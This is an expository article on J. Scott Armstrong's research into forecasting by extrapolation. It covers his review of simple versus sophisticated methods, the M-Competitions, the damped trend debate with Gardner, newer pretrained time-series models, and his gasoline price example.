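# J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting by extrapolation: simple methods, damped trends and long horizons

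## The 1984 review: 39 tests of simple and complex extrapolation

Extrapolation means projecting a series only from its own past values. A shop is extrapolating if it predicts next week's sales from the sales of earlier weeks, without taking account of other information such as a planned price cut. Firms extrapolate to plan stock and production, and demographers to project populations. Since about 1960, statisticians have devised increasingly elaborate methods of extrapolation. J. Scott Armstrong (1937–2023), who taught marketing at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, spent much of his career studying whether the added complexity made forecasts more accurate.

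Before graduate school, Armstrong worked as an industrial engineer for Eastman Kodak in Rochester, New York, according to the Wharton School's *J. Scott Armstrong* (2023), and he took his doctorate in management at MIT in 1968. Penn Almanac's *J. Scott Armstrong, Marketing* reports that he joined Wharton as an assistant professor straight after MIT, became an associate professor four years later and a full professor only in 1998, and retired in 2020. He founded the *Journal of Forecasting* in 1982. He also co-founded the International Institute of Forecasters and its *International Journal of Forecasting*, according to the institute's *In memory of Professor J. Scott Armstrong*.

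The forecast horizon is how far ahead of the last observation a forecast reaches. The simplest extrapolation is the no-change forecast, also called the naive forecast or the random walk, which sets every future value equal to the latest one. Researchers use an out-of-sample test to find out whether another method beats it, because a method can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. They hold back the last stretch of a series, fit the method to the rest, and compare the forecasts with the values held back.

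### Exponential smoothing and the Kodak test

Exponential smoothing is one step up from the no-change forecast. It keeps a running average and moves that average part of the way towards each new observation. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, writes the level at time $t$ as

$$\bar{Y}_t = \alpha Y_t + (1-\alpha)\bar{Y}_{t-1}$$

where $Y_t$ is the latest value and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the old average is 100 and the new observation is 110. The new average is 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 100 = 102, and 102 becomes the forecast for every later period until more data arrive. If the next observation is 95, the average slips to 100.6. The latest observation always has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on down. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the no-change forecast. Fuller versions smooth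 a trend and a set of seasonal factors in the same way.

In *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, Armstrong (1984) describes work he did at Kodak in the early 1960s. The company needed weekly forecasts of colour-print orders to schedule part-time workers and control its stock, and a man who had done the job for many years made them by judgment. Armstrong removed the seasonal pattern from the orders, corrected for trading days and holidays, and applied exponential smoothing to the level and the trend. His model beat the experienced forecaster for almost all items on past data, and beat him again in a side-by-side trial over the next six months. Armstrong gave no error figures, and this was one department of one company. He had built the model from methods published before 1960, so in 1984 he asked whether anything published since would have improved on it.

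### What the review counted

Armstrong looked for every published study that compared the forecasts of simpler and more sophisticated extrapolation methods. He searched the library and relied heavily on experts to point him to other studies. He found 39, none from before 1960, six from the 1960s and 25 from the 1970s.

He then rated the methods for sophistication, with no-change and constant-trend forecasts at the bottom. Exponential smoothing ranked above the moving average, even though it takes less computation. Methods whose parameters change as data arrive ranked higher, as did models with more terms or more complicated relations to time. The most prominent sophisticated approach was the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies the correlations between present and past values, picks a model from a large family called ARIMA, estimates it, and checks the leftover errors for any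 remaining pattern.

In 21 of the 39 studies, the differences between the simple and sophisticated methods were negligible. Of the other 18, 11 favoured the more sophisticated method and seven the simpler one. Armstrong then excluded six of the 11. Later researchers had challenged three of them, and the other three showed only that exponential smoothing, which forecasters already had in 1960, was superior. That left five studies favouring the more sophisticated method and seven favouring the simpler one.

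Neither tally shows that simple or complex methods are more accurate. A fair coin tossed 18 times gives a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 almost half the time. Armstrong also discounted some of the studies that favoured complexity but reported no similar check on the seven that favoured simplicity, and he acknowledged that the ratings were subjective. A more serious problem is that a count of studies ignores the size of both the effects and the tests. A large gain for a complex method counts the same as a trivial loss, and a test on a thousand series counts the same as a test on five. A difference rated "negligible" in a small study may be a real one that the study was too small to detect. Armstrong recognised some of these problems and called for quantitative reviews, or meta-analyses, of the same literature. His count does support the weaker claim that a quarter-century of research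 had produced no gain large and regular enough to be noticeable across 39 comparisons.

The largest of the studies is better evidence than the count. Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982), in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, reported the first of the M-Competitions, public contests that compare many forecasting methods on the same set of series. Specialists applied 24 methods to as many as 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series and forecast up to 18 months, eight quarters or six years ahead. They applied Box-Jenkins to a sample of only 111 series because it took an analyst more than an hour per series. Over all the data, none of the leading methods had an average rank significantly different from that of plain exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. However, methods that also project a trend did better on yearly series, while plain smoothing did better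 on monthly series and on those from individual firms. To explain this pattern, Makridakis and colleagues hypothesized that sophistication does not help when a series contains a lot of randomness.

Armstrong did not think that clumsy use of the complex methods explained the result. He cited a 1983 experiment in which students with modest training did as well as experts when using Box-Jenkins and other methods, and a 1984 comparison in which an automatic Box-Jenkins program also matched the experts.

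### Why a better fit does not mean a better forecast

An extra parameter lets a model fit the noise in a series as well as the pattern, and the noise will not repeat. Armstrong cited a result by Johannes Ledolter and Bovas Abraham that each unnecessary parameter raises the mean square forecast error by about 1/n, where n is the number of past observations. Three unnecessary parameters would therefore raise the error by about 12 percent with 25 observations, but by almost nothing with 1,000. In a simulation by Derek Bunn, errors grew both when the model was too complex for the situation and when it was too simple, for instance when it had no trend and the data did.

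Self-adjusting parameters are a sensible idea that ran into this problem. When a method's forecasts start to go wrong, the series may have shifted, so the method raises $\alpha$ automatically to catch up. Four studies in the review favoured such methods, three found no difference and three found them less accurate. Reanalyses then overturned or cast doubt on three of the favourable results. In a simulation, Douglas Kahl and Ledolter found that adaptive methods help when the true parameters drift, but otherwise react to random noise and make the errors larger. They doubted that anyone could tell the two situations apart in real data.

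Armstrong was much more hopeful about averaging the forecasts of several methods. In four small studies, an average of two forecasts had an error 12, 17, 60 and 80 percent below the typical error of its components. In a fifth, an average of five forecasts of air travel cut the error by 64 percent. These figures make averaging look better than it is, because the absolute error of an average can never exceed the mean absolute error of its components. If one forecast is 10 too high and another is 6 too low, their average misses by 2, while the mean of the two misses is 8. If both are too high, by 10 and by 6, the average misses by 8, the same as the mean.

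Better support came from studies with more series. Using 80 monthly series, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger found that adding a second forecast usually improved even the best single one. Spyros Makridakis and Robert Winkler, using the 1,001 series of the M-Competition, found that adding methods brought substantial benefits up to the fourth or fifth, though each addition helped less than the one before.

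Based on these findings, Armstrong advised practitioners to adjust the data for outliers, trading days and seasons, then use something like exponential smoothing to estimate the trend and seasonal factors. He recommended spreading the budget over three or four inexpensive methods that people in the organisation can understand, making the methods as different as possible, and taking a simple average of the forecasts. One question he left for research was whether forecasters should shrink a trend when it implies a large change.

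### Ord's objections and the reply

The journal *Interfaces* printed the review with comments. Carl Christ, an economist at Johns Hopkins, pointed to econometric models, which forecast from causes rather than by extrapolation. He said the best of them usually beat forecasters who didn't use such models, with errors for US national product below one percent two or three quarters ahead and of one to two percent six quarters ahead. Beyond six quarters, he said, their forecasts got worse and diverged from one another. Armstrong agreed that causal factors should improve longer-range forecasts and called for more research.

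Keith Ord of Pennsylvania State University made the more damaging criticism. Box and Jenkins recommended at least 30 observations for choosing a model, and more for monthly seasonal data. Ord said most series in the M-Competition were shorter. On a short series the procedure tends to select a simple model, and one of the simplest ARIMA models produces the same forecasts as exponential smoothing. The expert and the beginner then produce identical forecasts, so the study finds them equally accurate. Ord added that even when they choose different models, their errors often converge as the horizon lengthens.

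This makes the 21 ties weaker evidence that complex methods have nothing to offer. The practical advice still largely holds, because someone with 25 observations who starts with exponential smoothing gets much the same forecast for less work. Armstrong conceded the point about conditions and wanted Box-Jenkins tested where its supporters expect it to do better, with ample data and forecasts one step ahead. He also acknowledged that the review had "focused solely on extrapolation methods for short-range forecasting", so the 39 studies don't directly show how well these methods forecast decades ahead.

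In a 2001 chapter, Armstrong counted again to see whether methods more complex than exponential smoothing improve accuracy. Of 32 studies, 18 showed no gain from complexity, nine favoured the simpler method and five the more complex one. This count mostly reuses the 1984 evidence, because he took the studies from a list in his 1985 book, leaving out those that others had challenged and those that compared smoothing with moving averages. The chapter also included newer evidence from the second M-Competition, where the median error of Box-Jenkins on 29 monthly series forecast in real time was 17 percent greater than that of a naive forecast.

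### Where complexity now pays

Simple methods did well in the first three competitions, as INSEAD Knowledge summarises them, but sophisticated ones gained a significant edge in the fourth, M4, which was held in 2018 and had 100,000 series. However, all six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than a benchmark that averages three simple methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The organisers' paper, *The M4 Competition*, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical methods. The winner, by Slawek Smyl, was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, and its error was close to 10 percent below the benchmark's.

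That benchmark, an equal average of three kinds of exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data, is very nearly what Armstrong advised in 1984, so M4 allows a direct test of his advice. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) rescored the published M4 entries on 1,000 of the monthly series and added newer methods, including TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026. The scores below combine two error measures and are scaled so that the no-change forecast on seasonally adjusted data scores 1.

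| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| No-change forecast, seasonally adjusted | 1.000 |
| Average of three exponential-smoothing methods | 0.911 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Smyl's hybrid (M4 winner) | 0.848 |
| FFORMA (M4 runner-up), a combination with learned weights | 0.831 |

Armstrong's recipe reduces the error of the no-change forecast by 9 percent, and the best M4 entry reduces the recipe's error by about another 9 percent. By this measure, complexity now improves accuracy about as much as the recipe did. However, these series are long, with a median history of 281 months, and extra parameters do the least harm on long series.

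The next two competitions moved away from pure extrapolation. In the first, described by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, contestants forecast 42,840 related series of Walmart's daily unit sales 28 days ahead. Machine-learning methods built on decision trees took the top places. These methods could learn from thousands of similar products at once, but contestants also had data on prices, promotions and special events, so we cannot use M5 to settle questions about forecasting a series from its own past.

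A trivial benchmark performed well in M6, which was about financial markets. Teams estimated the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would finish in each fifth of the ranking by return, and the benchmark put 20 percent on every fifth. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports that of the 163 teams that took part from the start, 38 beat the benchmark over the year and only three beat it in all 12 months.

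TimesFM-3 belongs to the newest class of methods, pretrained time-series models, which are neural networks that learn from a huge number of series and then forecast a new one without being fitted to it. These models rank highest on the 100 tasks of *fev-bench* (2025). *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 as the top five of 29 methods. The model in *t0* (2026) ranks behind TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2, with a skill score of 46.7 percent, where zero is the score of the seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the last seasonal cycle.

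A seasonal no-change forecast is easy to beat, though, and models may have been trained on public test data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, of which only about 6 percent had never been used to train any of them. To avoid this problem, they first generated 7,200 artificial series from nine known processes and forecast 12 steps ahead. Across 36 combinations of process and series length, TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in 16 and a classical method in 20. The advantage of TimesFM-3 was that it avoided very large errors. Its error was never more than 1.31 times the lowest, whereas every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the lowest in at least one combination. On one strongly seasonal process with at least four full cycles of data, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3.

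They then forecast 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the end of TimesFM-3's documented training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean scaled error, at 0.540, compared with 0.556 for an average of three classical methods and 0.607 for TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 was significantly more accurate than the seasonal no-change forecast, but its differences from the other methods were not statistically significant. Automatic ARIMA descends from the Box-Jenkins method, which Armstrong classed as sophisticated in 1984, so this result doesn't support the case for simple methods, as he defined them, either.

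Pretrained models seem to help most on short records, where Armstrong expected complexity to do the most harm. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory cut each M4 series to its last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a scaled error of 1.046, against 1.096 for the best classical method, though they did not test the difference for significance. The old argument about idle parameters depends on a model having to estimate them from the series being forecast, whereas a pretrained model has already estimated them from other series.

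Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, also found that the results depended on the amount of data. They compared older pretrained models with classical methods on 30 datasets, varying how much history the classical methods could train on. The best pretrained model won at every amount on 16 datasets. To beat it, a classical method needed at most 5 percent of the data on six datasets and at least 20 percent on the other eight. They averaged each large collection into a single series, which removes much of the noise that has favoured simple methods since 1982, so the count of 16 may be too high.

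The new models do less well at longer horizons. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory extended their artificial series to 48 steps, automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst-case error from step 25 onwards, excluding one process that grows and then levels off. In the longest series from that process, the values had flattened near 200 before the forecast began, but all three pretrained models in the test forecast a decline. TimesFM-3's average forecast had fallen to 128 by the last step. Its scaled error over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for the no-change forecast.

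## The damped trend: how far ahead to carry a trend

In 1984 Armstrong asked whether forecasters should shrink a trend that implies a large change. He already leaned towards yes, having advised giving uncertain trends less weight in his 1978 book *Long-Range Forecasting*. He later wrote that he had inferred this advice from earlier research, and that the first direct test came out in 1985.

In the first M-Competition, methods that projected a straight line did badly more than a few steps ahead, typically because they overshot. A commercial system called FORSYS, which flattened its trends as the horizon grew and flattened them most in noisy series, was among the most accurate at long horizons, but it was proprietary and outsiders knew little about how it worked. Everette Gardner directed operations analysis for the US Navy. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015)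 recalls worrying that the Navy was also over-forecasting, in its case demand for repair parts, which usually leads to excess stock. He worked out a public method with Ed McKenzie, a statistician at the University of Strathclyde.

### Level, trend and damping parameter

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, started from Charles Holt's method of the 1950s, which smooths a trend as well as a level. They added a damping parameter φ, normally between 0 and 1, which multiplies each projected increment to give the next. With $\bar{Y}_t$ for the level and $T_t$ for the trend, the method has three equations:

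$$\bar{Y}_t = \alpha Y_t + (1-\alpha)(\bar{Y}_{t-1} + \phi T_{t-1})$$

$$T_t = \gamma(\bar{Y}_t - \bar{Y}_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\,\phi T_{t-1}$$

$$\hat{Y}_{t+h} = \bar{Y}_t + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,T_t$$

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 10 per period and φ is 0.9. The forecast rises by 9 in the next period, then by 8.1, then by 7.29. If the next observation is 115 and α is 0.5, the first equation sets the new level at 112, halfway between the forecast of 109 and the observation. The level has risen by 12, while the damped trend implied a rise of 9, so if γ is also 0.5, the new trend is 10.5. The third equation then projects from the new level and trend.

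A φ of 0 removes the trend and leaves simple exponential smoothing, while a φ of 1 gives Holt's straight line. For values in between, the forecast levels off at a ceiling that depends heavily on φ. The table shows forecasts starting from a level of 100 and a trend of 10.

| φ | 1 period ahead | 5 periods | 10 periods | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 109 | 137 | 159 | 190 |
| 0.95 | 109.5 | 143 | 176 | 290 |
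| 0.98 | 109.8 | 147 | 190 | 590 |
| 1 (undamped) | 110 | 150 | 200 | none |

Gardner and McKenzie chose the parameters that gave the smallest squared errors when forecasting past data one step ahead. The four values of φ give almost the same forecast one step ahead, so past data may be of little help in telling a ceiling of 190 from one of 590. The difference matters little when planning next month's stock but a great deal when forecasting decades ahead.

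In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) later interpreted φ as a probability. They treat a series as a sequence of straight segments. In each period the current trend continues with probability φ. Otherwise a new trend replaces it, with a slope that is zero on average. The chance that today's trend is still running h periods from now is therefore φ^h, and the expected increment in that period is φ^h times the trend, which is what the forecast equation adds. A trend is expected to run for another φ/(1−φ) periods. For φ = 0.9 that is nine periods, which at 10 per period gives the 90 between the level and the ceiling. For φ = 0.5 it is one period, and Gardner advises using simple smoothing whenever φ is estimated at below about 0.5.

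On this account, the forecaster does not know which way the series will go once the current trend breaks. A forecaster with good reason to expect further growth should damp the trend less than the formula does. Much of the later argument between Gardner and Armstrong was about who has such reasons and when.

Damping also works on a multiplicative trend, which grows by a constant percentage. Gardner (2006), in *Exponential smoothing*, describes a version by James Taylor that raises the growth ratio to the power φ + φ² + ... + φ^h. At 10 percent growth per period, a series at 100 would reach 259 after ten periods without damping. With φ at 0.9, it would reach 175 after ten periods and never pass 236.

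### What the tests found

Gardner and McKenzie tested their method on the 1,001 series of the first M-Competition, over the same horizons. They compared it with Holt's undamped method and used the same starting procedure for both. The figures are absolute percentage errors.

| Steps ahead | Mean, undamped | Mean, damped | Median, undamped | Median, damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
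| 4 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| 18 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 11.9 |
| All horizons | 18.1 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Damping cut the mean error by about 10 percent and the median error by less than 5 percent, though the median error was slightly higher for forecasts four and six steps ahead. Damping made little difference in a typical series. Much of the gain came from avoiding some very bad forecasts, which is still useful if one such forecast could lead a company to order far too much stock.

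Starting values mattered more than damping. In the original competition, Holt's method had a mean error of 48.3 percent at 18 months. Gardner and McKenzie cut this to 24.8 percent just by estimating the initial level and trend differently, and damping cut it further, to 21.7 percent.

Only the monthly series go beyond eight steps, so the gains at 12 to 18 steps are gains at 12 to 18 months. The yearly series reach six years ahead, and there the results were much less favourable to damping. In a subsample of 111 series, the best φ was below 1 for only about 20 percent of the yearly series, and accuracy on yearly data was about the same as Holt's. For quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic, φ was below 1 more than 70 percent of the time and damping improved accuracy. (Armstrong later quoted these percentages as if they described all 1,001 series.)

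Gardner and McKenzie had also designed their method in response to the competition's results and then tested it on the competition's series, so tests on other data were important. One came from the Navy's inventory system. Gardner reports that, compared with simple smoothing, the damped trend allowed the Navy either to hold 7 percent less inventory, saving $30 million, or to keep the same inventory and cut the average delay in filling an order from 32 days to 26. An undamped trend consistently overestimated demand.

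Armstrong quickly accepted the result, and in *Research on Forecasting* (1986) he made damping the one exception to his verdict that sophisticated extrapolation had not been worthwhile. By 2001 he had included damping in his principle that forecasters should be conservative when the situation is uncertain, and he added that longer horizons need more damping. He also advised against projecting an acceleration (a trend in the trend). In the eight studies he found, an acceleration term improved accuracy in one and reduced it in five, though none of the researchers had picked situations where one would expect acceleration.

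In 2006 Armstrong reviewed ten papers on damping and put the average error reduction at about 4.6 percent. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, returned to those papers, found relevant figures in eight, and calculated a reduction of 12 percent. The estimate rose because they averaged the results differently, not because they had new experiments. Damping improved accuracy in all but one of the eight papers. The papers are not independent of one another, because Gardner wrote or co-wrote three and at least two used the 1,001 series of the first M-Competition. Few other people were testing the method. Of 65 studies that applied exponential smoothing to real data outside the competitions, Gardner found only seven that had considered a damped trend, and five of those were his own.

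The third M-Competition, M3, provided 3,003 new series. Gardner and McKenzie fitted their method to them, estimating the starting level and trend in two ways. The best φ was between 0 and 1 for 84 percent of the series when they used the first five observations, and for 70 percent when they used the whole fitting period. For annual series, the figures were 71 and 57 percent. The choice hardly affected accuracy, with a mean error, by a symmetric percentage measure, of 13.5 percent one way and 13.8 percent the other. If the share of damped trends can shift by 14 points with so little effect on forecast accuracy, a fitted φ below 1 is weak evidence that a particular trend is about to fade.

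The Theta method, which does not damp its trend, was more accurate than the damped trend in M3, the only such result Gardner knew of in 2015. Rob Hyndman and Baki Billah had shown that Theta is equivalent to simple smoothing plus a fixed trend equal to half the slope of a straight line through the data. In the example above, if that slope were also 10, Theta would forecast 105, 125 and 150 after one, five and ten periods. Its forecast would start below the damped one, overtake it at the 14th period and keep rising without limit. So Theta shrinks trends too, and more severely at first. Its success supports shrinking trends but casts doubt on the idea that a projected trend has to level off, at least within M3's horizons of up to 18 months or six years. Gardner pointed out that Theta did much worse than the damped trend on a set of telecommunications series.

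### A new meaning for "conservative"

Gardner and Armstrong both valued damping but disagreed about how to decide on it. Gardner estimated the damping parameter φ from the data. Armstrong, with Fred Collopy, built a system of 99 rules that chose and weighted methods based partly on what experts knew about a series. Gardner noted in *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (1999) that the damped trend was not among the methods the system could choose.

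In the 2015 paper, Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe wanted to extend his approach into one rule for all forecasting, "be conservative". At first they meant what Armstrong had always meant, that forecasters should predict less change when they are uncertain. This led to contradictions. If a poor country has just removed large barriers to trade and investment, a forecaster who trims its growth forecast is ignoring relevant knowledge. They therefore redefined a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the situation and about forecasting methods. That often still means damping the trend, but not when the trend is long and steady and has persistent causes, as in their example of Moore's law.

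The new definition is more sensible but harder to test. Under the old one, the more conservative of two forecasts was the one closer to no change. Now two forecasters who disagree about what we know can both call their forecasts conservative. Goodwin (2015), in *Is a more liberal approach to conservatism needed in forecasting?*, warned that the word "conservative", and presenting many principles as one golden rule, could lead to misunderstandings. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that Goodwin had offered no better word and that theirs fitted at least some common usage.

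They derived 28 guidelines from the rule, covering judgment and causal models as well as extrapolation, and then looked for papers that compared forecasts made with and without each one. They counted 102 of 105 papers in favour, including those where the conservative forecasts were only about as accurate as the others.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that following a guideline reduces error by 31 percent on average. The warning in the reply to critics that violating a guideline increases error by 44 percent describes the same effect. If a forecast that violates a guideline has an error of 100, one that follows it has an error of about 69.4, and 100 is 44 percent more than 69.4.

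The average is also a poor estimate of any one guideline's effect. It weights all 20 guidelines equally, although ten of the estimates come from one paper each. A 64 percent reduction found in a single paper counts as much as a 15 percent reduction averaged over 14 papers. The estimate for damping unstable trends is 12 percent.

### When to damp: the guidelines and Gardner's objections

Four of the guidelines concern trends. One covers contrary series, in which the recent trend runs against what experts expect from the causes affecting the series. The other three call for modifying the trend when the series is unstable, when the forecast horizon is longer than the historical record, or when the short-term and long-term trends point in different directions.

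The eight papers on damping all come under the guideline on unstable series, and Gardner agreed with that guideline. His one reservation was that people find it hard to judge how unstable a series must be before they should damp its trend, so he would fit the damping parameter φ and use the result to decide.

If the horizon is longer than the record, Armstrong and colleagues advise damping the trend towards zero as the horizon increases and averaging it with the trends of analogous series. They cite one study, in which Malcolm Wright and Philip Stern forecast the first-year sales of new drugs from 13 weeks of data. Forecasts based on the average growth of similar products had errors 43 percent smaller than those of a standard marketing model. This is good evidence for using analogies, but Wright and Stern did not test damping.

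Gardner thought this guideline too cautious. He regularly forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem. Mergers and policy changes often made the older data irrelevant, so his horizon was longer than his useful history, but he had strong reasons to expect growth throughout. Green and colleagues conceded that their evidence was a single study but found the logic compelling. They argued that nobody should have much confidence in a forecast of dramatic change over 50 years that rests on five years of data.

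Both points can be right. Gardner knew things about airlines that his short series did not contain, so a forecast of growth would be conservative by the paper's own definition. The five-year record in the reply comes with no such knowledge. The remaining dispute is over the default for someone who has only a short series, where the argument from logic is reasonable but untested.

The guideline on conflicting trends has weaker support. Forecasters who follow it bend the short-term trend towards the long-term one as the horizon lengthens, assuming that the causes have not changed much. Suppose sales grew by 10 a year for 30 years and have fallen by 4 a year for the last three. With an ordinary damped trend, the forecast decline fades until sales are flat. Under the guideline, the decline turns back into growth, so "damping" here can mean forecasting more change.

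Armstrong and his co-authors found no study that tested the guideline. Gardner knew of no evidence either, and thought it could easily go wrong because long-term trends end, and the end first looks like a short-term departure. When a product leaves the growth phase of its life cycle, a forecaster who follows the guideline will keep predicting a recovery. Green and colleagues agreed that there was no comparative research, but argued that a long series contains more knowledge about the trend than a short stretch of it, and that forecasters should follow the guideline until research suggests otherwise.

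That argument assumes that the last three years are noise, which is the point at issue. If they are a turning point, the thirty years of growth are misleading. The guideline allows for this by requiring that the causes be unchanged, but a forecaster who could tell whether they had changed would have little need of the guideline. On present evidence, the ordinary damped trend is the safer choice because it assumes neither direction.

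### Fixed rules against selection by data

Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, objected to fixed rules in general. They used the 998 monthly M3 series with at least 126 observations. They fitted the methods and classified the series on the first 90 observations, then forecast up to 18 months ahead over the next 36 observations. The scores below are relative to a no-change forecast on seasonally adjusted data, which scores 1.

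| Method | All 998 | Seasonal (608) | Non-seasonal (390) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend, seasonally adjusted | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Holt-Winters (seasonal, undamped trend) | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

The damped trend had the lowest error overall, 13 percent below that of Holt-Winters, and Fildes and Petropoulos took the poor performance of Holt-Winters as support for damping. But they concluded that a rule such as "be conservative" is less effective than choosing a method by the characteristics of the series, and that following the rule can make forecasts much less accurate.

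Their main example was a group of 224 series on which ARIMA had been the most accurate method in the earlier data. ARIMA also did well in the later data, scoring 0.939 over all 18 months, against 1.123 for simple smoothing. But the damped trend scored 0.933 on the same series, so choosing ARIMA for its record gained nothing over using the damped trend on every series. The example counts against the rule only if the rule is to use simple smoothing.

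Whether it does is unclear. Fildes and Petropoulos found the rule hard to translate into a choice of method. They considered simple smoothing conservative, but thought the damped trend followed the rule only in its treatment of trend and not overall, because it allows for both trend and seasonality. Green and colleagues replied that the damped trend satisfies most of the relevant guidelines, and so counted the same results as support for the rule. The rule is too loose for a test like this to confirm or refute it, since critics and proponents can read the same table in opposite ways.

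The reply also stressed that the damped trend had beaten ARIMA in all eight of Fildes and Petropoulos's groups of series, though one of these results is a tie when rounded to two decimals. It did not mention simple smoothing, which beat both methods on the non-seasonal series and on those that the critics had classed as unpredictable. Simple smoothing's results are better evidence for using the data to select a method than the ARIMA example is. A forecaster who had checked the first 90 observations for seasonality, and used simple smoothing on the series without it, would have had an error about 8 percent lower on those 390 series than one who used the damped trend on them all. Part of the difference probably comes from needless seasonal adjustment, since even the no-change forecast did 3 percent better when those series were not adjusted.

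## Gasoline prices and global temperature: trends, judgment and knowledge of causes

Fildes and Petropoulos wanted forecasters to choose a method by looking at the data. Armstrong doubted that past data can show whether a trend is about to change, and he thought people who know what affects a series can judge this better. His main example was the price of gasoline in the United States, as seen by a forecaster at the end of 1981. He and Kesten Green later applied his forecasting principles to global temperature, and climate scientists replied that Armstrong and Green had ignored most of what is known about the subject.

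### Gasoline prices from 1981

The average pump price of gasoline had risen for years, so extrapolating the trend meant forecasting much higher prices. In his 2001 chapter, Armstrong first extended the data back to 1946, leaving out the Depression and the Second World War. He then adjusted for inflation, because inflation and the real price of fuel have different causes. In constant dollars, most of the upward trend disappeared, except for a jump from 1979 to 1981.

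Armstrong blamed the jump on collusion among oil producers. Economists expect collusion to break down, especially when many participants might cheat. He therefore suggested capping the three high prices at the highest price of the previous ten years, to keep them from distorting the long-term trend. He then drew a straight line from the 1981 price to the long-term trend line in 1987. He took the six-year return to trend from his work with Fred Collopy, where it had suited annual data.

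According to Armstrong, this forecast would have worked well from 1982 to 1997 and was more accurate than judgmental forecasts made in 1982. He showed the fit in a graph but gave no error figures. He raised the objection that the forecast relied on hindsight, and replied that the method follows general principles and that the economist Julian Simon had predicted in 1981 that the real prices of all natural resources would fall indefinitely.

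Simon's prediction shows that someone could foresee the direction in 1981, but it does not include the starting year, the cap or the six-year return. Armstrong and Collopy did not publish the work behind the six-year figure until 1992. The diagnosis was also open to dispute at the time. A forecaster who blamed the Iranian revolution and the war between Iran and Iraq, or dwindling reserves, would have projected prices differently.

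Gasoline prices rose again after Armstrong's graph ends. Official US data, adjusted for consumer inflation, put a gallon of regular unleaded at about $3.50 in 1981, $1.50 in 1998 and $3.60 in 2012, all in 2012 dollars. Extending his line would have given forecasts that were far too low from the mid-2000s until oil prices collapsed in 2014. The forecast was good for 16 years, but it looks successful partly because of the year in which the record stopped.

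### Extrapolation or judgment

Armstrong preferred extrapolation to judgment under four conditions: many forecasts to make, little knowledge of the situation, a stable situation, and experts who are likely to be biased. The first condition concerns cost. A firm that forecasts 50,000 products every week for each of the next ten weeks needs 26 million forecasts a year, too many to make by hand. Armstrong acknowledged that gasoline met only the condition about bias. His gasoline forecast depended on a judgment about cartels, whereas a pure extrapolation would have predicted rapidly rising prices.

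Judgment may do better than these conditions suggest, even without special knowledge. In the mid-1980s Michael Lawrence, Robert Edmundson and Marcus O'Connor asked people to extend series from the first M-Competition by eye, using only the past values. The forecasts were about as accurate as those of statistical methods. Armstrong also cites a study by Steven Schnaars in which people looking at scatter plots assessed the stability of a series as well as statistical measures did.

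These results don't fit well with Armstrong's early victory over the forecaster at Kodak. If eye and formula are equally accurate, the formula is the better choice for the firm with 26 million forecasts because it costs less. For a single important series, a forecaster loses little accuracy by using judgment and can bring in knowledge that the formula lacks. Bias is still a good reason for caution, because an oil analyst or a sales manager often has a stake in the outcome, unlike people extending unfamiliar series in an experiment.

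### Contrary series and rule-based forecasting

Armstrong and Collopy wanted to use experts' knowledge without asking them for a forecast. They asked only for the causal forces, meaning whether known factors, taken together, push a series up, down or back towards some level. A series is contrary when its trend runs against these forces, as when sales have been falling even though the number of customers, their incomes and the quality of the product are all rising. Real gasoline prices in 1981 were also contrary for anyone who shared Simon's view.

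Their simplest rule was to ignore a contrary trend and forecast no change. They compared this forecast with Holt's straight-line trend on 20 contrary series. The no-change forecast's median absolute percentage error, the middle error when each is expressed as a percentage of the outcome, was 18 percent lower one year ahead and 40 percent lower six years ahead. Twenty series is a small sample, but they found similar gains in hundreds of forecasts from four other data sets.

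Later they examined 4,062 forecasts from 44 annual series, of which about one-sixth were contrary. In those, 81 percent of the errors were in the direction of the causal forces. When experts expected growth and Holt's method projected a decline, for example, the outcome was usually above the forecast. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because the researchers made many overlapping forecasts from each series. Researchers who assign causal forces to old series also risk hindsight bias, since they may remember what happened to car sales or populations in those years.

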